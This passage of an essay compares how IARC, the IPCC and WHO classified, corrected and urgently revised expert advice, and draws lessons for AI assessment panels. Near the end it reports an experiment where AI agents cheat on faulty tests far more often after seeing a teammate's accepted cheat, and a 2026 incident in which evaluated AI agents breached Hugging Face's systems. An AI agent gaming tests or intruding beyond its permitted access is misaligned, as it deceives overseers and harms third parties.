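IARC's classification of aspartame also depended on a single judgement, the grading of three liver cancer studies as "limited" evidence. The working group found the animal and mechanistic evidence limited too, but at that grade neither was enough for Group 2B. If it had graded the liver cancer studies "inadequate", aspartame would have gone into Group 3.

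### What readers made of the categories

Researchers have studied public reactions most closely for radiofrequency fields, the radiation that mobile phones emit. IARC (2011) convened 31 scientists from 14 countries, who put the fields in Group 2B. The press release mentioned a study in which the heaviest phone users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a brain cancer.

Newspapers tried to explain Group 2B by naming other things in it. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty pointed out that they could make phones sound dangerous by comparing them with the pesticide DDT, or harmless by comparing them with coffee, which was also in Group 2B at the time.

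In 2012 Peter Wiedemann and colleagues invited all 27,000 students at the University of Innsbruck to take an online survey about the press release, and 2,013 did. When asked what a 40% increase meant, most chose "4 in 10". The release had not said how common glioma is, so the researchers counted only "a number above zero" as correct, and about 10% of the students picked it. Glioma affects about 4.7 adults in 100,000 each year, so a 40% increase would add about 1.9 cases per 100,000.

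These figures appear in EMF Refugee's *Comments on "Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields"* (2014). The blog accuses the researchers of trying to undermine IARC but agrees that most laypeople misunderstand the terms. The 10% probably exaggerates the confusion, because "a number above zero" is an odd answer to choose. The popularity of "4 in 10" is better evidence of confusion, because it is the mistake English and Slevin feared people would make about meat.

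Explaining the difference between hazard and risk seems to help less than one might hope. *Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which one group read the original release, a second read it with added text presenting it as a hazard identification, and a third read it with added text presenting it as a risk assessment. The hazard version reduced the number of people who mistook the release for a risk assessment, but it did not change how risky people thought phones were. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European food safety report, most participants took the text for a risk assessment whichever version they read. People who believed that IARC had only identified a hazard saw less risk, but the experiment does not show that the belief was the reason.

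Another experiment tested whether readers would apply the verdict too widely. Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, randomly assigned 629 people to read either an excerpt from the release or one of two versions stressing that the possible risk concerned only mobile phones. Afterwards all three groups saw more risk than before in phones, and also in phone masts and power lines, and the added explanations made no difference.

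*Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,520 Swedes in April 2024, nine months after the aspartame announcement. Of those surveyed, 45.3% thought artificial sweeteners increase the risk of cancer, while 17.4% thought mobile phones do. Aspartame and phone radiation are both in Group 2B, so the public was evidently not basing its views on IARC's groups alone. We can't tell whether the announcement made people more worried about sweeteners, because there is no earlier survey for comparison.

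### Should IARC abandon hazard categories?

Some toxicologists want to replace classifications that consider only hazard. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* argues that sorting substances into hazardous and non-hazardous encourages disputes, because so much depends on which category a substance is put in. Each camp then gathers evidence for the answer it wants. The problem is worst when the classification triggers a severe measure such as a ban. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* proposes three bands that take account of how potent a substance is and how it causes cancer.

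IARC has four groups and bans nothing, so this criticism applies more directly to laws that treat its groups as a yes or a no. For example, California added glyphosate to its official list of carcinogens in 2017 because of IARC's classification. But the complaint about potency does apply to IARC, which puts processed meat in the same group as mustard gas.

IARC replies that it names hazards even when the risk looks low because many people may be exposed to an agent at low levels, and because exposure in many populations is unknown. It also describes hazard identification as a first step that lets other bodies estimate risks for their own populations. This defence is good for an industrial chemical in countries that do not monitor their workers, but weaker for sweeteners and meat, because diet surveys show roughly how much people eat. IARC leaves policy to governments, but it also states in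 its rules that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", so it should expect people to treat its classifications as warnings.

The critics' bands would not fully solve the problem, because ranking carcinogens by potency could also mislead people. A potent carcinogen that never leaves a sealed reactor poses less risk than a weak one in a food everyone eats.

IARC revised its rules in 2019 but kept groups that reflect only the strength of evidence. It changed the title of its series from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards". The old title used "risks" for a series that assessed hazards, so IARC had caused some of the confusion itself. It also cut the number of groups from five to four, as BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC* notes. It dropped Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", which had contained a single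 chemical. The new title is more accurate, but the phone experiments suggest that it will not help ordinary readers much. Publishing an estimate of the risk beside the classification, as WHO did for aspartame, seems more promising than a new title or abolition.

### From what a model can do to what it will do

IARC can stop at hazards because other bodies carry on from there. JECFA had decades of data on aspartame and a committee ready to use them. AI has no comparable division of labour, so a panel that reports that a model can help someone break into a computer network would be making a hazard claim that nobody else is sure to turn into a risk estimate. To do that itself, the panel would need the following:

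| Needed for a risk estimate | Processed meat | AI-assisted cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Grams eaten a day, from diet surveys | How many attackers use the model, and with which safeguards in place |
| Baseline | A 7.9% lifetime risk of bowel cancer without it | How often the attackers would succeed without it |
| Added effect | 18% more per 50 grams a day | How much more often they succeed with it |
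| Severity | How often the cancer is fatal | The damage from each successful attack |

Laboratory tests can help estimate the added effect, but companies hold most of the exposure data. Developers can see how people use the models on their own servers, but once they release a model's weights, even they can no longer see how people use it.

In Vaid's experiment, a teammate's accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%, but the risk in real use also depends on exposure, meaning how often agents meet those conditions. Suppose, using invented fractions, that one real task in 1,000 has a faulty test like those in the experiment, and that agents see an accepted cheat in a tenth of those cases. That would add about five cases of cheating per 100,000 tasks. The large increase in the experiment is therefore compatible with a small increase across all tasks, though a company that ran a million tasks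 a day would still have about 50 extra cases daily. The companies that run the agents are in the best position to measure the real fractions.

This method works for harms that happen often enough to count. Past records don't provide a rate for an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so a panel would have to calculate one under stated assumptions and show how the result changes when the assumptions change, as UNSCEAR did for low doses of radiation.

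Fixed categories are harder to transfer to AI, because IARC classifies things that stay the same. Aspartame is always the same molecule, so its classification can stand until new studies justify another meeting. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools within weeks, and may keep the same name. Even for things that don't change, a classification can lag behind the evidence. Scimex's *WHO review confirms mobile phones not linked to brain cancer* describes a later review that found no link, but phones stay in Group 2B unless IARC reclassifies them.

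An AI panel could avoid this by classifying abilities instead of models. Once researchers have shown that some AI system can find exploitable flaws in software, that finding stays true. But as models improve, more abilities would enter the top group, and governments could no longer use the groups to decide what to deal with first. Findings that AI cannot do something would become outdated much sooner. IARC limits its rare findings of no effect to the doses and periods that researchers studied, and an AI panel would need similar limits on its findings of inability, as it would on its evidence grades.

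The panel could still borrow IARC's practice of judging different kinds of evidence separately. Reports of real incidents would correspond roughly to studies of people, controlled tests to animal experiments, and research on a model's internal workings to mechanistic evidence. The panel could then publish a dated statement of how strong the evidence is that a model has an ability, and give its best estimate of how often that ability causes harm or say that it has none.

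If governments or companies attach consequences to such categories, they should expect disputes like the one the toxicologists describe. Developers already set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit to stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. A developer whose model is close to a threshold has a reason to argue that it falls just short.

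## Correction: the Himalayan glacier error and the 2010 review of the IPCC

IARC can reclassify a substance when new studies appear, but an assessment body also needs a way to correct a finding that was wrong when it was published. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was badly wrong, and the IPCC took nearly three years to admit it.

A panel is correctable if it can find, admit and repair its mistakes. Even an accurate panel, which seldom makes them, may give outsiders no way to report an error. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), an article on a website run by climate scientists, argues that an organisation should be judged by how it deals with errors, not by whether it makes any. This is a little generous, because governments may act on a wrong finding before the panel corrects it. But readers who cannot check a report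 themselves have more reason to trust it if they know the panel would consider other people's objections.

### Where the date came from

The claim appeared in a chapter on Asia by Working Group II, the part of the IPCC that covers the impacts of climate change. The chapter said the glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It also said their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year.

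*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) traced the chapter's references. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken the claim from a 1999 *New Scientist* news story. That story was about an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The area figures probably came from a 1996 paper about glaciers worldwide, which gave the year as 2350. Someone seems to have miscopied it as 2035. Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, so the chapter's starting figure for their area was about 15 times too large.

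The WWF report was grey literature, meaning it was published outside peer-reviewed journals. The IPCC allowed such sources if authors checked their quality, which the Asia authors evidently had not done.

### How it survived review

*Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, could reconstruct what went wrong because the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Six experts read the first draft of the section and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors changed nothing and recorded that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the Karakoram range, where some glaciers were growing, and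 supplied references. The authors replied that they could not obtain the references.

India's government objected to the claim in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference. In response, the authors removed or reworded the claim in the summary but left the mistake in the chapter.

The volunteers were busy handling about 37,000 comments on Working Group II's drafts, more than 1,500 of them on the Asia chapter. But the IPCC had glaciologists who could have helped. RealClimate (2010) points out that Working Group I, which covers the physical science, had written a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice for the same assessment. Georg Kaser, who helped write that chapter, was the first to discover the error in Working Group II's volume.

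### What glaciologists believed, and what the IPCC admitted

In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina, who saw no sign that the glaciers were retreating abnormally fast. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Pachauri had some reason to doubt the paper, since Raina also suggested that the glaciers might be responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. Cogley and colleagues considered that idea just as mistaken as the IPCC's claim. But this did not mean Raina was wrong about the IPCC's error, and Pachauri himself had been repeating the 2035 date.

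Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had since 1960. They also found that the rate of retreat in the Himalayas was not exceptional compared with other regions. The glaciers were still melting, though. Kargel (2010) titled a message to colleagues *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, and a 2019 regional assessment projected that about a third of the ice in the wider mountain region would disappear by 2100 even if the world limited warming to 1.5 °C.

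In a statement on 20 January 2010, the IPCC's leaders expressed regret, called the estimates "poorly substantiated" and blamed poor application of the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2010). They did not say that the 2035 date was wrong or promise a correction. They said that the assessment's broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers and water supplies was sound, which was true, because that conclusion did not depend on the date.

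The InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC for taking more than a month to respond after the error became widely known. The IPCC's leaders explained that the main communications post was vacant and that the teams behind the 2007 report had disbanded. The delay gave others time to interpret the mistake. AFP's *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (2010) quotes India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, as feeling "vindicated". Ramesh also believed there was no conclusive evidence linking global warming to the melting of glaciers, a much larger claim than the error could support.

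### Two reviews of the same report

According to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Review Backs U.N. Climate Panel Report* (2010), the IPCC admitted a second mistake, overstating how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Its report gave 55%, but the correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of river flooding. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, had supplied the faulty wording and then audited the report's regional chapters for the Dutch government, so it was hardly independent.

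The PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the substance of the findings in *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010). According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, PBL examined 32 summary statements and found no significant errors in them. It did find smaller mistakes in the chapters, such as a projected 50 to 60% fall in the productivity of West African anchovy fisheries, which came from misreading a source. PBL also complained that IPCC authors had not always shown how they reached their judgements, and that the summaries singled out the most important negative effects. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, rejected the complaint about emphasis, asking in Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report* whether authors should have stressed "trivial positive impacts" when the main ones were all negative. Governments had agreed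 in advance to this emphasis on negative effects, but a reader who did not know that could easily take the summary for a balanced list.

The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures but not its science. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and Pachauri had requested the review in March 2010. The council appointed 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They held three meetings, heard from the IPCC's critics as well as its officials, and received comments from more than 400 people. Another 12 experts reviewed their draft, and the council published the report on 30 August. The report recommended that IPCC chairs serve only one term, although Pachauri was already in his second.

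The reviewers found the IPCC successful overall but thought it had outgrown its management. Member governments met about once a year, and nobody had clear authority to act between meetings. The reviewers also found that review editors, the experts who check how authors handle comments, did not use their full powers.

The reviewers rejected a ban on grey literature. They cited a study of the IPCC's 2001 report in which journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% on impacts and only 36% on ways to limit climate change. Much of what the IPCC needed to know about energy or farming came from companies, governments and farmers' cooperatives. The existing rules were adequate, but authors often ignored them and rarely marked which sources had not been peer reviewed.

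The reviewers also criticised how Working Group II expressed uncertainty. Its authors had assigned "high confidence", meaning about an eight-in-ten chance of being right, to statements too vague to refute. The reviewers wanted authors to describe how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes.

| What the council recommended | What the IPCC did |
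|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between plenaries, including three independent members | Created one in 2011, without the independent members |
| An elected executive director | Refused, and kept an appointed head of its secretariat |
| One term for the chair and working group co-chairs | Agreed, for later elections |
| Review editors who make authors deal with serious comments | Revised the review rules, but working group leaders still choose the editors |
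| Clearer rules on grey literature | Barred blogs, social media and broadcasts, but still allowed other unreviewed reports if authors check them |
| Consistent language for uncertainty | Issued new guidance for its next report |
| A conflict-of-interest policy for leaders and authors, who had none | Adopted one in 2011 |
| A communications strategy, with quick replies to criticism | Adopted one in 2012 |

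The InterAcademy Council said in its *Statement by IAC* that it was pleased. Beck and Siebenhüner, in *Learning*, are less impressed. They argue that the IPCC's governments settled for the lowest common denominator because they had to agree by consensus, which made the process clearer to insiders but not to the public.

The executive committee's lack of independent members supports their criticism. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, lists its members as the chair, the vice-chairs and the working group co-chairs, with senior staff as advisers. These people run the reports, and the committee may have to approve corrections to them. Other problems have also lasted. In March 2026, a paper on the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2026) still called for clearer criteria for choosing review editors and a clearer definition of a conflict of interest.

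### The error protocol

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for handling errors, and it later added deadlines (IPCC, 2013). This was the reform most closely related to the glacier error, though the council had not explicitly recommended it. Anyone can report a suspected error to the secretariat. The working group's current leaders decide whether it deserves action and consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree they made a mistake, they usually write the correction themselves.

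If they disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If the dispute continues, it goes to at least three experts who had no leading role in either the old assessment or the current one. If they cannot resolve it either, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", telling readers that the issue remains unresolved. The deadlines allow about eight months for these stages before anyone drafts a correction.

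The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. Without this limit, critics could reopen every chapter whenever a new study came out. The protocol is weaker on openness. The IPCC posts corrections online, but it keeps its log of reported errors internal, and when it rejects a claim it has to tell only the person who complained. According to Pielke (2010), PBL had recommended a public website for submitting possible errors. Pielke, a political scientist, thought that PBL's own audit contained an error about American hurricane losses.

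### Did the affair damage public trust?

The InterAcademy Council wrote that polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science. In one of them, a BBC poll of 1,001 British adults in February 2010, 25% did not think the world was warming, up from 15% the previous November. But about three-quarters of those who had heard about flaws in the science said this had not changed their view of the risks.

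The glacier error's effect on public trust is hard to separate from that of the release of climate scientists' hacked emails two months earlier. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in 2008 with one of 1,001 around the New Year of 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% to 74%, mainly because trust fell among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. The interviews ended before the glacier story made headlines, although the study is often cited in discussions of the IPCC's troubles.

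A Stanford survey led by Jon Krosnick is more useful because it asked about the IPCC directly. Of 1,000 Americans interviewed in June 2010, only 13% had both heard about the controversy over the IPCC's reports and concluded that climate scientists were untrustworthy. Overall, 71% trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, about the same as in the two previous years. The controversy therefore probably had little effect on the American public. None of these surveys covered India, where the error mattered most, or the officials for whom the IPCC writes.

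### Correcting an AI assessment

A ban on grey literature would leave AI panels with little to assess. AI researchers usually post their work as preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and developers describe their safety tests in their own documents.

An AI panel could easily adopt the IPCC's other safeguards. It could mark every unreviewed source, as the council wanted, and require authors to trace each important claim to its origin. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, contributors are also supposed to archive a copy of anything that exists only in electronic form, which would help when a developer can revise a web page overnight. Under the same procedures, experts from one working group check passages where its subject overlaps with another's, and an AI panel could likewise ask security researchers to read what economists had written about cyberattacks. Publishing review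 comments with the authors' replies would be as useful, because without them the InterAcademy Council could not have shown how the glacier claim survived review.

Tracing a claim to its source works less well when the source is inside a company. Cogley and colleagues could read the unpublished study behind the *New Scientist* story, but an outsider who traces a claim about an unreleased AI model may find only the developer's summary of its own test. In that case, the panel should tell readers that nobody independent has checked the claim.

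An AI panel would also need a shorter timetable than the IPCC's. Eight months is tolerable for a chapter on glaciers, but by then an AI panel might have published its next annual report. The panel should keep the distinction between an error and new knowledge. Otherwise, a developer could demand the "correction" of an accurate but unflattering finding because it had since released a better model. The panel could mark such a finding as superseded and leave the original text in place.

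Neither AI body appears to have published an error procedure like the IPCC's. The General Assembly's resolution on the UN AI panel does not provide for one. The International AI Safety Report issued two updates between its first and second editions, but these covered new developments. A reader who finds a mistake has no published route for reporting it. The UN panel's co-chairs are still writing its rules, so they could add a public address for complaints, a deadline of a few weeks for replies, and a list of rejected claims with the reasons.

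## Urgency: expert advice during H1N1 and COVID-19

The IPCC can take eight months to correct a chapter on glaciers without doing much harm, but in an epidemic a government may have to order vaccines or close schools within days. Experts then have to give advice before the evidence is settled. Some of that advice will be wrong even if they do their work well, so the people who receive it need to know how confident the experts are and when to expect a revision.

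During an epidemic WHO has three tasks, which the public often confuses and WHO has sometimes confused itself.

| Task | Question | Who does it at WHO |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring an emergency | Does this outbreak need a coordinated international response? | The Director-General, after consulting an Emergency Committee |
| Estimating severity | How many people will become seriously ill or die? | WHO staff and outside epidemiologists |
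| Recommending action | What should governments, doctors and the public do now? | The Director-General for temporary measures such as travel advice; WHO departments and guideline panels for most of the rest |

A virus that spreads fast but is usually mild may justify declaring an emergency without justifying a vaccine for everyone.

### H1N1 and the six phases

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to tell WHO about outbreaks that might threaten other countries. On 18 April 2009, according to *Global health security and the International Health Regulations*, the United States reported a new strain of H1N1 influenza in two boys. The same virus was soon found in Mexico, where people had been falling severely ill for weeks. On 25 April, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, convened an Emergency Committee and declared the first emergency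 under the current regulations.

WHO had a separate six-phase scale for influenza, which measured how far a new virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Phase 4 meant that the virus was causing outbreaks in whole communities, phase 5 that such outbreaks had reached two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 that they had reached another region. *Lessons Learned from Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 Pandemic Response in Thailand* (Ungchusak, Sawanpanyalert and colleagues, 2012) records that WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. It declared phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June.

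Early in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, nobody could say how dangerous the virus was. Early counts tend to make a virus look deadlier than it is, because doctors notice deaths first and many people with mild flu never see a doctor. In May 2009, researchers using Mexican data estimated that about four cases in 1,000 were fatal. By December, a study of New York and Milwaukee had put the figure at about one in 2,000 people with symptoms, or lower. Counts of confirmed deaths, however, made the virus look less deadly than it was. Laboratories confirmed just over 18,000 deaths worldwide, but in 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

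A dispute over the meaning of "pandemic" added to the criticism of WHO. Until early May 2009, a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then removed the phrase. Its formal phase definitions had never required severe illness, but critics suspected that WHO had changed the meaning to justify declaring a pandemic.

Some governments also had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect when WHO declared phase 6, so a declaration about geographic spread triggered spending that should have depended on severity. *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting* cites estimates that Britain spent £1 billion on drugs and vaccines for the pandemic and that companies made £4.5 billion to £6.5 billion in profit from the vaccines.

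### The secret committee

WHO named the chair of the Emergency Committee, John Mackenzie, but withheld the other members' names until August 2010, when the pandemic was over. It said it wanted to shield them from outside pressure. This was a real concern, since a declaration can hurt a country's tourism or make a company a lot of money, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

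In June 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for manufacturers. The guidance had encouraged governments to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Some had disclosed their ties in journals, but WHO had not published those ties. These charges were mostly about planning before the pandemic. But when WHO finally named the committee's members, some of them had also declared ties to companies that made flu drugs or vaccines.

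Chan had by then proposed an outside review, and Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), which contains the review's report, says the reviewers had "unfettered access to internal documents". They took evidence from the *BMJ*'s editor and from vaccine makers, and opened their main hearings to the press. Mackenzie, whose own committee was under review, was originally one of the reviewers, but he resigned and appeared as a witness.

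The reviewers found no evidence of misconduct. They noted that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was plainly spreading in several regions, which does not fit the theory that it rushed to help vaccine makers. The failure to find misconduct means more here than it would have in the earlier tobacco inquiry, because WHO had lost or destroyed many of the files that inquiry needed. It still can't rule out that a consultant's ties had influenced his judgement, because files would not show that.

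The review did criticise WHO for keeping the names secret, managing conflicts of interest poorly, making the phases too complicated and having no consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told countries to assess their own risks. It also began work on a separate method for rating severity, as *Incidence, Severity and Impact of Influenza* describes. Five years after the outbreak, Fineberg said in CIDRAP's interview *Fineberg* that he still knew of no steps towards the emergency fund his committee had recommended. WHO created one in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

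### A week's delay over COVID-19

WHO published the names of the members of the Emergency Committee that met on 22 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in China. They split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency, and met again the next day. By then China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members thought it was too early to declare one, and complained that the regulations let them answer only yes or no. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could have declared an emergency without a majority, but he waited.

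WHO's Director-General declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, after WHO's Emergency Committee changed its advice. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, and another 18 countries had 83 between them. China's total had grown almost fourteenfold in a week, though part of the increase came from laboratories catching up on testing people who were already ill.

In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It criticized governments more harshly, calling February a "lost month" because so many of them waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration might therefore have achieved little. The panel also wanted WHO to be able to publish information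 about outbreaks and send investigators without a government's permission.

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024 to create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Unlike the influenza phases, this definition includes severity. The amendments also require the Director-General to tell governments who sat on the committee and what evidence supports any temporary recommendations. They took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. But governments did not add the intermediate alert, below a full emergency, that the committee had asked for in January 2020, or give WHO the right to investigate without consent.

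### Masks and airborne spread

In late January 2020 WHO advised that healthy people did not need to wear masks in public, because there was no evidence that masks would protect them. It also worried that masks would run short and give wearers a false sense of security. On 5 June it changed its advice and told governments to encourage fabric masks where the virus was widespread and people could not keep apart.

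WHO acknowledged in June that it still had no direct evidence from studies of healthy people wearing masks against COVID-19. The main change was in the indirect evidence, including signs that infected people could pass on the virus before they felt ill. The early advice had mixed a judgement about evidence with a recommendation about scarce supplies. WHO could have said that masks might help but that health workers needed the available ones first. That advice would have been easier to revise once people could make their own masks.

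WHO's mistake on airborne spread was worse because WHO presented it as fact. On 28 March 2020 it posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its experts reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which can infect people at a distance through tiny particles that linger in the air, and they wanted strong evidence before applying the term to the coronavirus. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for WHO to recognise the danger of airborne spread. WHO accepted within days that it was possible in crowded indoor spaces, but did not plainly call the virus airborne on its website until December 2021.

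The delay had practical consequences, since opening a window does more against particles that hang in the air than against droplets that soon fall to the floor. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist for most of the pandemic, later said the agency should have acknowledged airborne transmission much earlier. An organisation that presents its judgement as provisional can update it by explaining what is new, without having to admit a mistake as it would after announcing a "fact".

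### Living guidelines

WHO's advice on treatments was easier to revise because it took the form of a living guideline, in which a panel updates individual recommendations as evidence arrives instead of rewriting the whole document every few years. WHO published the first version of its guideline on COVID-19 drugs on 2 September 2020 and kept the GRADE method for rating the certainty of evidence.

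The first version dealt with corticosteroids, cheap drugs that suppress the immune response. RECOVERY, a British trial, had posted its results on 22 June. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the corticosteroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those not given it. Patients who needed no oxygen got no benefit and may have been harmed. WHO's panel waited for reviewers to combine these results with those of other trials, then strongly recommended corticosteroids for severely ill patients and advised against them for milder cases. This took ten weeks, which is a long wait for a patient on a ventilator, although very fast for a WHO guideline. Britain had authorised its hospitals to use dexamethasone on the day the trial announced its findings.

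The recommendation on remdesivir, an antiviral drug, shows how updating worked:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2020 | WHO's Solidarity trial reports 301 deaths among 2,743 hospital patients given remdesivir and 303 among 2,708 not given it |
| 20 November 2020 | The panel conditionally recommends against the drug for hospital patients |
| 22 December 2021 | A trial in 562 high-risk patients outside hospital reports that 0.7% of those on remdesivir needed hospital care for COVID-19 or died, against 5.3% on placebo |
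| 22 April 2022 | The panel conditionally recommends it for patients with milder illness at high risk of going into hospital |
| 16 September 2022 | After further trial results, the panel conditionally recommends it for severe illness, but not for the most critically ill |

The first update took five weeks and the second took four months. The panel's April 2022 advice was consistent with its first recommendation, because the new trial covered patients whom the first recommendation had not covered. In September the panel changed its advice for some hospital patients, which it could do because its earlier recommendation was conditional and based on uncertain evidence. Readers could see which trial prompted each change.

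### The Surgisphere data

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were trying, were more likely to die. WHO suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial within days.

The data came from a small American company, Surgisphere, which claimed to collect records from hospitals around the world. Outside scientists soon noticed that the study counted more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking to see the data. Surgisphere refused to give the full records to independent auditors, citing agreements with its clients. WHO resumed the trial on 3 June, and three of the study's four authors retracted the paper the next day.

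Pausing the trial was defensible, since WHO was responsible for the patients' safety and could reverse the decision, as it did after nine days. *The Lancet* and its reviewers made the larger mistake by publishing a result that depended entirely on records nobody else had seen. Later that month WHO ended the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial on better evidence, after RECOVERY had randomly assigned patients to the drug and found that it did not save lives.

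### Waiting or revising

The best case for waiting comes from 1976, when a new swine flu killed an American soldier. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness, Guillain–Barré syndrome, in about one in 100,000 of them. Researchers also later linked Pandemrix, a vaccine used in Europe during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, to narcolepsy in some children and teenagers. Vaccinations can't be undone, and advisers who raise false alarms may find that people ignore the next one.

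The case for acting early and revising later is that waiting is also a decision, and the harm it does grows every day of an epidemic. If cases double every three days, a delay of nine days leaves eight times as many people infected. Early action can also produce the missing evidence, because a declaration prompts countries to look for cases. Many governments told WHO's review committee that it is better "to err on the side of safety" when the possible harm is serious.

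The two positions differ mainly on whether an action can be undone. In an earlier book on the 1976 affair, Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that officials should have decided whether to make the vaccine separately from whether to give it, and planned in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. By that standard, WHO should have recommended fabric masks sooner, because they were cheap and people could stop wearing them. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, add that advisers should not confuse what could happen with what is most likely, and that critics should judge a decision by the evidence available at the time.

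### The UN AI panel's first thematic brief

According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that AI agents it was evaluating had breached Hugging Face's systems. The incident led to questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to ban superintelligence. On 21 September the UN AI panel published a brief about the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

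The brief took two months, which is fairer to compare with the ten weeks for the corticosteroid guideline than with the week WHO took to declare an emergency over H1N1, because the brief is an assessment. Waiting for the next annual report would have taken about eight more months. The panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, which made them more likely to notice it. However, the diplomatic calendar may also have influenced how long the experts spent checking the text.

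The evidence was better than Surgisphere's. The panel used disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. The panel also relied on what it calls an independent investigation by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. But OpenAI had engaged METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, not establish the root cause.

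Review is the brief's weakest point. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions no outside reviewers. The panel labelled the text an "advance unedited version", a standard UN label for documents that UN editors have not finished editing. The label does not show whether specialists checked the science. The panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, which is a good start towards a living document. It could also explain each change, so that readers could follow the revisions as they could with the advice on remdesivir.

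The panel did better at separating fact from forecast. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to the press release, the brief discusses what the incident shows separately from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This is close to what Leung and Nicoll recommended. But the press release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping claim to base on one incident, even with the wider research the panel cites. Many more people will read the press release than the brief, just as more people read WHO's web page on pandemics than its phase definitions.

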